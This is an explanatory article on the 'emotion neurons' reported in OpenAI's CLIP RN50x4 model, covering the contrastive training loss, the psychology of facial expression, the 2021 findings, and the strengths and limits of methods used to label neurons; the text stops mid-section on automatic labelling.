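# Emotion neurons in CLIP: what they respond to, how they were labelled, and what they show

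## CLIP, its image neurons, and the vocabulary of emotion

Emotion neurons are units inside CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions. Researchers at the company reported them that year and named them after emotions and mental states based on the pictures that activate them. These labels can be wrong, so it helps to know first what CLIP computes, what counts as one neuron in it, and what psychologists mean when they call an emotion visible.

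### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns the pixels of a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of writing into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space that the two encoders share. CLIP measures how well a picture and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To compute it, CLIP scales both arrows to length one, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products. A higher cosine means a better match.

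Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. Ordinary emotion words must easily meet that threshold, so the captions presumably contain many of them, but the training objective had no separate set of emotion labels.

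The team first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise standard object classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order. They then gave the encoders the easier task of producing embeddings that show which caption in a batch belongs to which picture. This made learning about four times more efficient than predicting which words occur.

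Written out, the objective is fairly short. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, and let $t$ be a positive multiplier. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

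The first fraction is the probability of the right caption out of all $N$ captions, given the image, and the second is the probability of the right image out of all $N$ images, given the caption. Training lowers $L$ by pushing both probabilities towards one.

The multiplier $t$ determines how much a small difference in angle matters. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (one divided by 0.07), let training adjust it, and capped it at 100. The usage notes for OpenAI's *CLIP* code describe the output scores as cosines times 100. In their example, which has one image and three candidate captions, "a diagram" gets a probability of 0.993, "a dog" 0.004 and "a cat" 0.003. At a multiplier of 100, a lead of only about 0.055 in cosine is enough to produce this result.

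A batch of three invented pairs shows the loss at work. The first picture is of a woman laughing on a railway platform, with the caption "home at last". The second is of a woman crying on the same platform, with the caption "I hate goodbyes". The third is of a dog on a beach, with the caption "first trip to the sea". Suppose the encoders give these scores (cosine times 100):

| | "home at last" | "I hate goodbyes" | "first trip to the sea" |
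|---|---|---|---|
| laughing woman | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| crying woman | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| dog on beach | 21 | 22 | 28 |

For the laughing woman, the right caption gets $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{25}+e^{22})$, or 0.876. The same sum along the other two rows gives 0.844 and 0.997. Going down the columns, the right image gets 0.980, 0.721 and 0.980. Take the negative logarithm of all six probabilities, average them, and the loss is 0.112. (Had all nine scores been equal, it would have been $\log 3$, about 1.10.)

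Most of the remaining loss comes from the two women. Training lowers each wrong score in proportion to the probability assigned to it, so in the first row the pressure on "I hate goodbyes" is about twenty times the pressure on the caption about the sea. The platform is in both of the first two pictures, so the encoder can't use it to tell them apart, but it can use the expression on the face. An objective that has no explicit term for emotion can therefore still reward an image encoder whose output depends on facial expressions. This pressure doesn't guarantee what the network will learn, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

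The real batches held 32,768 pairs, or more than a billion possible pairings, so near misses of this sort must be common. Some of them aren't really mistakes, because the loss counts every caption except an image's own as wrong for that image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". If forty captions in a batch say that somebody is happy, the loss counts only one of them as correct for a given smiling face. A general signal for happiness therefore helps the encoder only up to a point, because it must also tell one happy picture from another.

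### What an image neuron is

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP. Three use a vision transformer as the image encoder, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. The other five use a convolutional network of the ResNet family. Research on emotion neurons has mostly used one of those five, RN50x4, which takes roughly four times the computation of the standard ResNet-50. Researchers probably chose it in large part because OpenAI released its weights and put pictures for every one of its neurons in an online catalogue, Microscope. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) point out in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that CLIP models often use a vision transformer instead. A result about RN50x4 therefore doesn't automatically carry over to other CLIP models.

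A convolutional network slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern is present at each position, and the next layer slides its own filters across those maps. Early filters detect edges and textures, which later filters combine into larger patterns. RN50x4 takes an image of 288 by 288 pixels. By the last convolutional layer, it has reduced the image to a grid of 9 by 9 positions with 2,560 channels, according to *DecomCAM* (2024), a paper on methods for showing which parts of an image matter to a network.

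From here on, an image neuron is one channel of a layer in the image encoder, and the layer is this last one unless stated otherwise. Each picture therefore gives a neuron 81 values, one per grid position. Bu and Gandelsman use "neuron" for the activation at each location, but the difference is mostly one of terminology, because the same filter computes the channel everywhere. It matters when someone reports a single activation for a whole picture, because they must have reduced the 81 values to one. An average favours a cue that fills the frame, while a maximum also picks up a small smiling face in one corner.

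Researchers must also choose whether to read a neuron's value before or after the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, 3.2 stays 3.2, whereas −1.5 and −6 both become 0. The last block of the network applies the ReLU after adding its new results to the input it received. Any study that reports negative activations has read the value before the ReLU. Negative values can indicate which pictures are least like those that activate the neuron, but everything downstream receives only the value after the ReLU, so the difference between −1.5 and −6 doesn't affect the embedding through that neuron.

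What lies downstream is a single step, attention pooling, which turns the 9 by 9 grid into one embedding of 640 numbers. Bu and Gandelsman set it out as follows. Treat the 81 positions as 81 vectors with 2,560 entries each, one entry per neuron. Put their average in front as an 82nd vector, and add to each a learned code for its position. Call the results $z_0$ to $z_{81}$. The embedding of image $I$ is then

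$$M(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{81} a_i^h(I)\; z_i\, W^h$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the same operation with different learned weights. $a_i^h(I)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to position $i$, and each head's shares add up to one. Each row of the matrix $W^h$ belongs to one neuron and gives the direction in which that neuron moves the embedding when it is active. Because the shares depend on the image, the same activation in the same neuron can contribute more to the embedding in one image than in another. A single fixed figure for how much a neuron adds to the match with a text therefore requires a linear approximation.

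People often use two kinds of image to describe what a neuron responds to. A feature visualization is an image made by optimization, which adjusts the pixels step by step so that the image strongly activates the neuron. A dataset example is an existing image chosen from a collection because it activates the neuron to a given level, often the highest.

### Words inside pictures

Reports on CLIP often mention that an image neuron "responds to text", meaning text that appears in an image. The neuron receives no input from the text encoder, since the two encoders share no layers and only their final embeddings are compared. A neuron that responds to the word "joy" does so because the word is in the picture, for example on a greeting card or a T-shirt, or because a researcher drew it in black letters on a white background and fed the drawing to the image encoder. A word drawn as an image in this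 way is called a rendered word.

So the image encoder must be able to read, in the limited sense that its output depends on what the letters spell. Radford and colleagues didn't build this ability in, but they noticed it early in development and then measured it. In one test, they took sentences from SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences marked as positive or negative, and turned them into images. They ran the images through the encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on the resulting representations. The classifier got 80.5% right, about the same as a simple baseline that used ready-made word vectors on the actual text (80%), and far below the best language systems of the time (97.5%). With no training on the task, CLIP scored 67.9%. It scored only 51% on photographs of house numbers, and did particularly badly on repeated characters and blurry images. These scores are not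 for RN50x4, but they show that the image encoder of a CLIP model can pick up something of a sentence's sentiment from pixels alone.

### Emotion categories, scales, and what a face can show

Psychologists describe emotions in two main ways, one of which is to sort them into categories. The best-known list goes back to Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who in the 1960s began to study whether people everywhere connect the same facial expressions with the same emotions. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* lists their six categories as anger, disgust, happiness, fear, sadness and surprise.

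The other way is to place every state on continuous scales, usually two. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Contentment is pleasant with low arousal, excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and boredom is mildly unpleasant with low arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant with high arousal, so they end up close together, which is the usual criticism of having only two scales. The two descriptions are compatible, since one can say that a face looks angry and also say where anger lies on the scales.

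Both leave open what is being described, so three things need separate names. A cue is something visible that people associate with an emotion, such as a smile, a slumped posture or the word "joy". A judgement is what an observer concludes about somebody's emotion. The felt emotion is the state the person is in. For example, a runner might cross the finish line with bared teeth and eyes screwed shut. These are cues. Someone who sees only her face may well judge that she is in pain, though she may be overjoyed.

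In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a long review of the evidence on facial movements, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenge the common assumption that one can readily infer a person's emotional state from the face. They note that this assumption influences legal judgements and national security protocols. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), Barrett and her co-authors accept that software might detect facial movements, but deny that it thereby detects what the movements mean psychologically.

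*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated the scenarios for 13 emotion categories, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial configurations that were even moderately reliable and specific; for the other ten categories the faces varied too much. This suggests that the link between an emotion and its facial cues is loose. Another group rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and their judgements shifted when they knew the scenario, which suggests that the link between a cue and the judgement is also loose. The emotions were acted, so neither result measures what anybody felt.

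Faces are still informative. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 videos of people reacting, identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) stress in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people express emotion with the whole body and in a context, so the face is not the only source of cues.

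CLIP's training data mixes the three in its own way. The pixels contain only cues, but the captions vary more. "I hate goodbyes" could be the crying woman's report of what she felt, a friend's judgement of her, or a joke by someone who found the photograph later. The loss treats all of these alike because its only inputs are the embeddings of the picture and the words, so it doesn't depend on who wrote the words or whether they were sincere.

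## The emotion neurons reported in 2021

Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) described the emotion neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published on 4 March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. The article appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal, which lists three anonymous reviews with it. According to the credits, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across a neuron for Spider-Man while looking through dataset examples, and then found many similar ones, which suggests that the search didn't start with emotion. Goh also discovered the emotion neurons, and Nick Cammarata studied them further and wrote the passages about them. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and of a second CLIP model, RN101, alongside the article, so outsiders could test the labels.

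The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the rendered word "spider", and the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing. Goh and colleagues call a neuron like this multimodal because it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its name. They compare it to a neuron in a human brain that Quiroga and other neuroscientists reported in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI extended the comparison to emotion, noting that researchers had also used electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients to record neurons that respond to emotions.

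In *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht calls the comparison with the brain "a little bit weird", because CLIP's training task requires high-level features anyway and the brain result is itself contentious. Gabriel Kreiman, one of the neuroscientists behind that result, now doubts that line of work. Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. They preferred to think of each neuron as the visual version of a topic, which responds to a subject and more weakly to things that go with it. If that is right, a happiness neuron detects happiness-related content, whether or not the picture shows a happy person.

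To survey what CLIP had learned, the team took neurons from the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted some of them by hand into families, such as regions, people, holidays, brands and emotions. Many neurons responded to several different categories, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*.

Goh and colleagues reported "dozens" of emotion neurons, each for a different emotion, without giving an exact number. Two dozen would be just under 1% of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4's last layer. They counted region neurons more precisely, by finding the five English words that most activated each neuron when rendered as images and checking how many were geographic. All five were geographic for 64 neurons, and after allowing for less obvious cases, they estimated that about 4% of the layer was regional. A similar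 count with emotion words would have given better support for the figure of "dozens".

### What activates each neuron

Goh and colleagues report that, as a group, the emotion neurons respond to facial expressions and body language in people and animals, to drawings, and to images of words. The evidence for individual neurons is patchier. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and "WTF", and it activates even when most of the face is hidden. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also lists widened eyes as a cue. If the eyes are the main facial cue, covering the mouth would make little difference. The creative neuron responds to art studios, which Goh and colleagues give as an example of a scene with the right "vibe".

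For several other neurons, the article's evidence is mostly indirect. The team searched for the captions that best match each neuron by changing a text step by step and keeping the changes that raised the score. They hand-picked the published examples from a set of 28. These captions go into the text encoder, so they indicate which texts the neuron helps a picture to match. They don't show that the neuron responds to the same words inside a picture, so the table below lists them in a separate column. A dash means that Goh and colleagues report nothing specific, not that they found no response.

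| Neuron | Face and body cues | Rendered words | Scenes and objects | Words in matching captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | smiles | "joy" | — | "smile", "happiness" |
| Surprised or shocked | widened eyes; most of the face may be hidden | "OMG!", "WTF" | — | "omg!", "shocked" |
| Crying | crying face, in a feature visualization | — | — | "crying" |
| Sleepy | — | — | — | "deep sleep", "wink" |
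| Evil | — | — | — | "angry", "evil", "sinister devils" |
| Creative | — | — | art studios | — |
| Silly expression or pout | duckface, peace signs | — | — | "silly pout craze" |
| Incarceration | — | — | jail | "inmate", "guilty" |
| Pornography | — | — | pornographic content | "erotic pleasure" |
| Question mark | — | question marks | — | "question" |

Some of the captions raise doubts about the labels. The sleepy neuron's captions include "wink", "temporary blindness" and "too bright" as well as sleep, so the label "closed eyes" would fit them about as well. The evil neuron's captions mention anger and "metalheads", so it may respond to angry faces, heavy-metal imagery, or both. The captions alone can't settle these cases, but looking at more pictures could.

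The names also vary somewhat. Goh and colleagues write of a "surprise" neuron when they describe its stimuli and a "shocked" neuron when they list captions. The two are probably the same, since "OMG!" appears in both places. But "shocked" may be the better label, because they break the word "surprised" down into two image neurons, one for shock and one for celebration.

The table leaves out several neurons that the article mentions only briefly or treats separately. The article lists "grumpy", "relaxed" and "soft smile" as components of emotion words but gives no stimuli for them. A "positivity" neuron, which Goh and colleagues discuss outside the emotion family, responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and even the Indonesian "Selamat". But they found no case in which CLIP's image encoder connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Another neuron is labelled "mental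 illness", which covers a broad category of states rather than a single emotion.

Many of these labels don't name emotions in the usual sense. Crying is a behaviour, sleepiness is a bodily state, and calling someone evil is a moral judgement. The article's text uses only two of the six categories on Ekman's list, happiness and surprise, as names for neurons.

Goh and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three reasons for including neurons such as the creative one. Emotion wheels (circular charts of feeling words) sometimes include these states, the neurons seem to play a role in captioning emotions and feelings, and a broader definition let the team explore more of the model. Only the second reason concerns what the neurons do in CLIP. It's a reasonable basis for studying them together, but a stricter definition of emotion would presumably lower the count.

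They also warn that the neurons respond to cues and needn't correspond to the mental state of anyone in the picture. For faces, they cite the review by Barrett and her co-authors. The warning also applies to rendered words. For example, a photo of a tired, unsmiling shop assistant under a poster that reads "JOY" could activate the happiness neuron, although she doesn't feel happy.

### Single expressions and secondary roles

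Most emotion neurons seemed very abstract to Goh and colleagues, but some simply respond to a particular facial expression or pose. Their example, the silly expression neuron, activates most for duckface (a pout people make for selfies) and peace signs. The label "silly" is an interpretation. People also make this face when they are bored or because everyone else in the photograph is doing it, so "duckface" would be a more cautious label that fits the evidence just as well. The pout neuron in the list of captions is probably the same one, because its caption contains both "silly" and "pout".

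Other neurons respond mainly to something other than an emotion but also help represent one. A neuron for jail and incarceration contributes to "persecuted". One that mostly detects pornography seems to contribute to arousal, which here presumably means sexual arousal and not the psychological scale. A neuron that responds most strongly to question marks contributes to "curious". Goh and colleagues also put a "rejecting" neuron in this group, with captions such as "blocked ! please stop hating on this". They also include the pout neuron, so their sorting is fairly loose.

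The evidence for these secondary roles is different. Researchers called the happiness neuron "happy" because of the pictures and words that activate it. They linked the jail neuron to feeling persecuted because of an attribution vector, a list of how much each image neuron adds to the match between an image and a given text. The article doesn't report that pictures of persecuted people activate the jail neuron. But if the attribution is right, this neuron would make a photograph of a prison match "I feel persecuted" slightly better, even if everyone in the photograph looked happy.

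Emotion words can also activate a neuron that wasn't classed in the emotion family. The rendered words "Afraid" and "Horror" both activate a neuron that Goh and colleagues call "terrorism/Islam", as do "Attack", "Allah" and "Muslim". They present it as an example of bias. If they had checked whether it contributes to any words for fear, they could also have counted it as a neuron with a secondary role in fear. Which neurons belong to the emotion family therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers ran and which association they considered the main one.

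### Why captions might produce emotion neurons

Goh and colleagues attribute the emotion neurons to the training task. A small change in someone's expression can completely change what a picture means, as with the two women on the railway platform, so a system that has to connect pictures with captions needs information about emotion.

They also argue more generally that networks trained on text tend to learn abstract features for topics. In CLIP, the embeddings of a picture and its caption have to line up, so either the text encoder loses its topic features or the image encoder develops visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues call the second outcome "inverse grounding". Grounding usually means tying a language model's words to something outside language, such as images, but here a vision network learns categories from language.

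If this is right, vision networks trained without captions should have fewer neurons of this kind. The article's only comparison is with a neuron from Inception v1, an older network trained to classify photographs by the objects in them. That neuron responds to human faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. One neuron is weak evidence about a whole network, and Goh and colleagues concede that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

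CLIP's developers also gave the researchers a version from earlier experiments, which had learned by predicting text piece by piece instead of by matching pictures with captions (the contrastive loss). The researchers wrote that its features "seem pretty similar". This suggests that the contrastive loss isn't essential, and that learning from pictures together with their text may be what matters. But the remark is a passing impression of CLIP's features in general, with no numbers, so it doesn't establish that the earlier version had a happiness neuron.

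It is harder to explain why single neurons carry this information. Feucht and Bau observe that the article only implies the exact reasons for these multimodal representations. The training task explains why the image encoder should carry information about emotion somewhere, but the encoder could spread this information over hundreds of neurons and match captions just as well. For example, OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise whether one of their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. CLIP also represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a neuron for each person.

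Chance also seems to affect which neurons form. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. Every model has a neuron for Australia, but some lack one for the United Kingdom and seem to represent it with a neuron for Europe instead. The article doesn't list the emotions that recur across models. Such a list would help to test the captioning explanation, because emotions that matter more for captions should get neurons more reliably.

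Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), with Chris Olah again among the authors, later gave a similar explanation for a language model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They argue that predicting what a person will write next often requires some representation of that person's emotional state, since a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one. They looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and found ones that represent emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their result fits the idea that training on human language produces features for emotion, but it doesn't show whether any single neuron could be called an emotion neuron.

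## How the neurons got their names

The neuron labelled "shocked" is probably the same one that responds to "OMG!" and "WTF". Goh and colleagues chose its label, like all the others, after looking at hundreds of stimuli that activate the neuron. They first surveyed the layer using dataset examples, rendered English words and feature visualizations, and later added visualizations steered towards a theme and a search for matching captions. The article doesn't record how they settled on this label, but one can work through each method on this neuron and see where it could go wrong.

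### The pictures and words that activate it most

To find dataset examples, researchers run a large collection of pictures through the image encoder and sort them by how strongly each one activates the neuron. Someone then looks for what the top pictures have in common. If most show wide-eyed faces and exclamations, "shocked" is an obvious name.

The pictures that activate a neuron most strongly are a small and unusual part of what it responds to. In *CLIP-Dissect*, a paper on automatic labelling, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) sampled pictures at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for several neurons in ordinary image classifiers. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% and 5%, many pictures were only slightly related to the label, unless the label was something simple, such as a colour.

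Part of the drop is arithmetic, as they point out, because a collection may contain few pictures of any one complex subject. Suppose that 500 pictures in a million show a shocked person. The top 1% is 10,000 pictures, so at most one in twenty of them can fit the label, however good the neuron is. The drop can therefore occur even when the label is right, but it still means that a page of top examples shows little about the neuron's ordinary behaviour. The collection also limits which alternative labels a person will think of. If it has no pictures of people at the dentist, nobody will notice that the neuron responds to them.

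The team rendered English words as black text on a white background and looked at which ones activated the neuron most. Only the ranking is informative, because the images look so alike. Across the whole layer, for example, the activations for "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before subtracting the average over 10,000 words.

A label can also be wrong because the neuron responds to spelling rather than meaning. CLIP has a neuron for "-ing" that seems to respond more strongly the fewer letters one would have to change to get "-ing", and another that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. So a list like "shock", "shocked" and "shocking" couldn't show whether a neuron responds to meaning or spelling. "OMG!" and "WTF" are better evidence of a response to meaning because they have no letters in common, but both are internet slang, so that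 label would also fit them.

### Images made by optimization

Feucht and Bau trace feature visualization to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed it in 2009. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on which pictures are in a collection. It can also help separate what a neuron responds to from what merely tends to appear in the same photographs.

Goh and colleagues give the example of a neuron in Inception v1, the older object classifier, that responds to both cars and cat heads. Its visualization showed a complete cat head, whiskers included, along with the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron responds to two different things, rather than to a feature they might share, such as headlights that look a bit like cats' eyes.

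A neuron with several facets is harder to visualize. The optimization often draws two facets on top of each other, which makes no sense to a viewer, or draws one and leaves out the rest. The "shocked" neuron responds to faces and to words, so a single image could easily miss half of that. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme. For a face facet, the team trained a linear classifier on the activations of a lower layer to tell pictures of faces from generic pictures. They then looked for the image $x$ that maximizes

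$$f(g(x)) + w^{\mathsf T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

- $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the lower layer, and $f$ is the rest of the network up to the neuron, so $f(g(x))$ is the neuron's activation. Ordinary feature visualization maximizes this term alone.
- $\nabla f(g(x))$ is the gradient, which gives the change in the neuron's activation for a small increase in each lower-layer activation.
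- $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The result is roughly how much each lower-layer feature contributes to the neuron.
- $w$ holds the classifier's weights, which are positive for features that indicate a face and negative for features that count against one. $w^{\mathsf T}$ multiplies each contribution by its weight and adds them up.

The second term is therefore large when the neuron is active because of face-like features. Suppose the lower layer has three features, for eyes, ears and letter strokes, each with an activation of 2. The neuron's gradient is 1.5 for eyes, 1.5 for letters and 0 for ears, which do not affect it. The classifier's weights are +1 for eyes, +1 for ears and −1 for letters. Eyes then add 3 to the second term, letters subtract 3, and ears add nothing. A simpler objective with $w^{\mathsf T}g(x)$ as its second term would reward ears as much as eyes, so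 the optimization would draw ears even though they do not affect the neuron. The team found that the version with the gradient produced far better images, and they believe the gradient filters out such irrelevant features.

For the "shocked" neuron, the face facet shows a face in wide-eyed shock. The expression is informative because the classifier was trained on faces in general (from two standard face datasets), not shocked ones specifically. But the objective favors faces, so the presence of a face is not informative. A neuron that responded mainly to exclamations in large type, and only faintly to faces, would still produce one. The team also selected which images to publish, showing for each neuron whichever visualization, ordinary or faceted, illustrated it best.

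A more basic doubt about the method is whether a network processes feature visualizations in the same way as photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using visualizations for the last layer of Inception v1, where each unit stands for a known class. For each earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by the visualization for a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. In the layers that scored close to 0, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of aeroplanes.

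They also built networks with deliberately misleading visualizations. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations and switches between two units depending on which it detects. The resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody tampered with CLIP in this way, so the experiment shows only that a neuron's visualization can fail to match what the neuron normally responds to.

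Their mathematical result explains why. A visualization shows, at best, the input where a function reaches its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, even knowing both the maximum and the minimum doesn't guarantee that one can tell which of the two a new input's value will be closer to. For example, a neuron that responds only to shocked faces could have the same visualization as one that responds quite strongly to all faces and a little more to one particular shocked face. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so visualizations may still be a good guide to many real neurons. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples.

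*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to this criticism with a method that starts from a photograph instead of random noise and penalizes changes that move an earlier layer's activations too far from their original values. With the right penalty, the network processed the altered photographs much as it processes natural ones. On average, they were even closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Conventional visualizations fail this test, according to the paper, which supports the criticism of the kind of image that Goh and colleagues published.

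Starting from a photograph of a startled person, the method might show whether the "shocked" neuron's activation rises more with wider eyes or a wider mouth. But the method can also add features that the network did not detect in the original image. When the researchers altered a picture of an iguana to activate the unit for school buses, parts of a bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the original. They therefore combine the method with a map of the regions that actually affect the unit.

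### A caption for a single neuron

To search for matching captions, Goh and colleagues approximate the match between a picture and a text as

$$\frac{x^{\mathsf T} W\, t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the list of 2,560 neuron activations, $t$ is the embedding of the text, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. If only the "shocked" neuron is active, everything except its own row of $W$ drops out, and the best text is the one whose embedding points most nearly in the direction of that row. The step-by-step search for that text, known as hill climbing, can get stuck on one that no small change improves, even if a very different text would score higher.

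The formula treats all positions in the 9 by 9 grid alike, an approximation the researchers call "somewhat extreme". It is least accurate when the cue occupies only a small part of the picture.

The three texts published for this neuron are half gibberish. One begins with "omg!" and has "shocked" inside a string of letters. Another mentions "shocked eyes" and a "scare", and the third contains "shocked" twice as a hashtag, followed by "horror theme". All three fit the label, but the team hand-picked them, so a reader can't tell how often the search produced texts that didn't fit.

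The method probably favours emotion words for another reason. CLIP learned from captions, and people who post a picture of a gaping face are more likely to write "shocked" than "open mouth". A neuron that detects only open mouths could therefore have "shocked" as its best text. That text would match the captions the neuron supports but poorly describe what it detects in the pixels.

### What the check on 50 neurons covers

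Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They classified 38 (76%) as interpretable, 9 (18%) as polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 3 (6%) as uninterpretable so far. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

This is decent evidence that people can make sense of most neurons in the layer, but not that "shocked" is the right name for one of them. If two dozen of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 are emotion neurons, a random sample of 50 has a better than even chance of containing none. Two people could also both find the "shocked" neuron easy to interpret but disagree about whether to call it "shocked" or "open mouth".

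The threshold also matters, because people are fairly generous with labels. When Oikarinen and Weng asked paid raters whether a label matched a neuron's top ten pictures, the labels from their method averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, but labels drawn at random from the dictionary still averaged 2.61. In a smaller test with three possible answers, two evaluators agreed on only 68.4% of the neurons, although they rarely gave opposite answers.

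Their automatic criterion counted 77.8% of the neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50 as interpretable. It defines "interpretable" differently, so the similarity to 76% may be a coincidence. Still, a figure of about three quarters doesn't seem to be unique to CLIP.

### Three labels for the same evidence

Consider "shock", "open mouth" and "internet reaction image" as labels for this neuron. The last one means the kind of picture people post to show how they feel about something, often an exaggerated face with a few words in large letters. A page of top examples full of gaping faces and captions reading "OMG!" would fit all three, because shocked people often have their mouths open and such faces are popular as reaction images. To separate the labels, one needs pictures in which these things come apart:

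| Picture | "shock" | "open mouth" | "internet reaction image" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in a dentist's chair | weak | strong | weak |
| News photograph of a wide-eyed witness with a hand over her mouth | strong | weak | weak |
| Captioned screenshot of a bored man rolling his eyes | weak | weak | strong |

Each cell gives the activation expected if the label were right. The published evidence already counts against "open mouth" as a complete description, because the neuron responds to the rendered words "OMG!" and "WTF", which contain no mouth, and stays active when most of the face is hidden. "Open mouth" could still be the best description of what the neuron detects in fully visible faces.

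"Internet reaction image" is harder to rule out because it accounts for the slang, exaggerated expressions and hashtags in the matching texts. But the other emotion neurons respond to different expressions, and a neuron for reaction images in general should respond to laughing and crying ones too. So "shock" looks like the better label, or perhaps "shock as people express it online". The team labelled pictures blind, across the whole range of activations, for a few other neurons but not for this one.

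There may also be no English word that exactly fits what a neuron responds to. Feucht and Bau, writing about language models, warn against assuming that a network divides things up the way researchers describe them. They suggest that a small model might have one feature for capital letters, while a large one has separate features for acronyms, constants in computer code and shouting.

### Automatic labels

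Looking through hundreds of stimuli per neuron takes too long for a layer of 2,560 neurons, so researchers have tried to automate the naming. An early method, Network Dissection, compared the image regions where a neuron is active with regions people had marked as "car", "grass" and so on. It could find only concepts that people had already marked, which is a serious limit for emotions.

Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, needs no marked regions. It takes a set of pictures and a list of possible labels, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every picture against every word. The program then runs the same pictures through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation for each. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 takes about four minutes.

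Label accuracy depends heavily on how agreement is measured. In the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class, plain cosine similarity found the correct label for 15.9% of units and the authors' preferred measure found it for 95%. The preferred measure uses only the neuron's top 100 pictures, so it misses how the neuron responds to other pictures, just as a person looking at top examples would.

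MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), describes each neuron in a phrase. The team showed people the 15 pictures that most activated a neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks and trained a captioning model on these descriptions.

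Both methods score a label $d$ for a neuron's top pictures $E$ in roughly the same way:

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

The first part is high if the label fits these pictures. The second part penalizes a label that would fit almost any neuron's pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. CLIP-Dissect's preferred version uses $\lambda=1$ and MILAN uses 0.2. With invented probabilities for the three rival labels, the choice of $\lambda$ changes the result:

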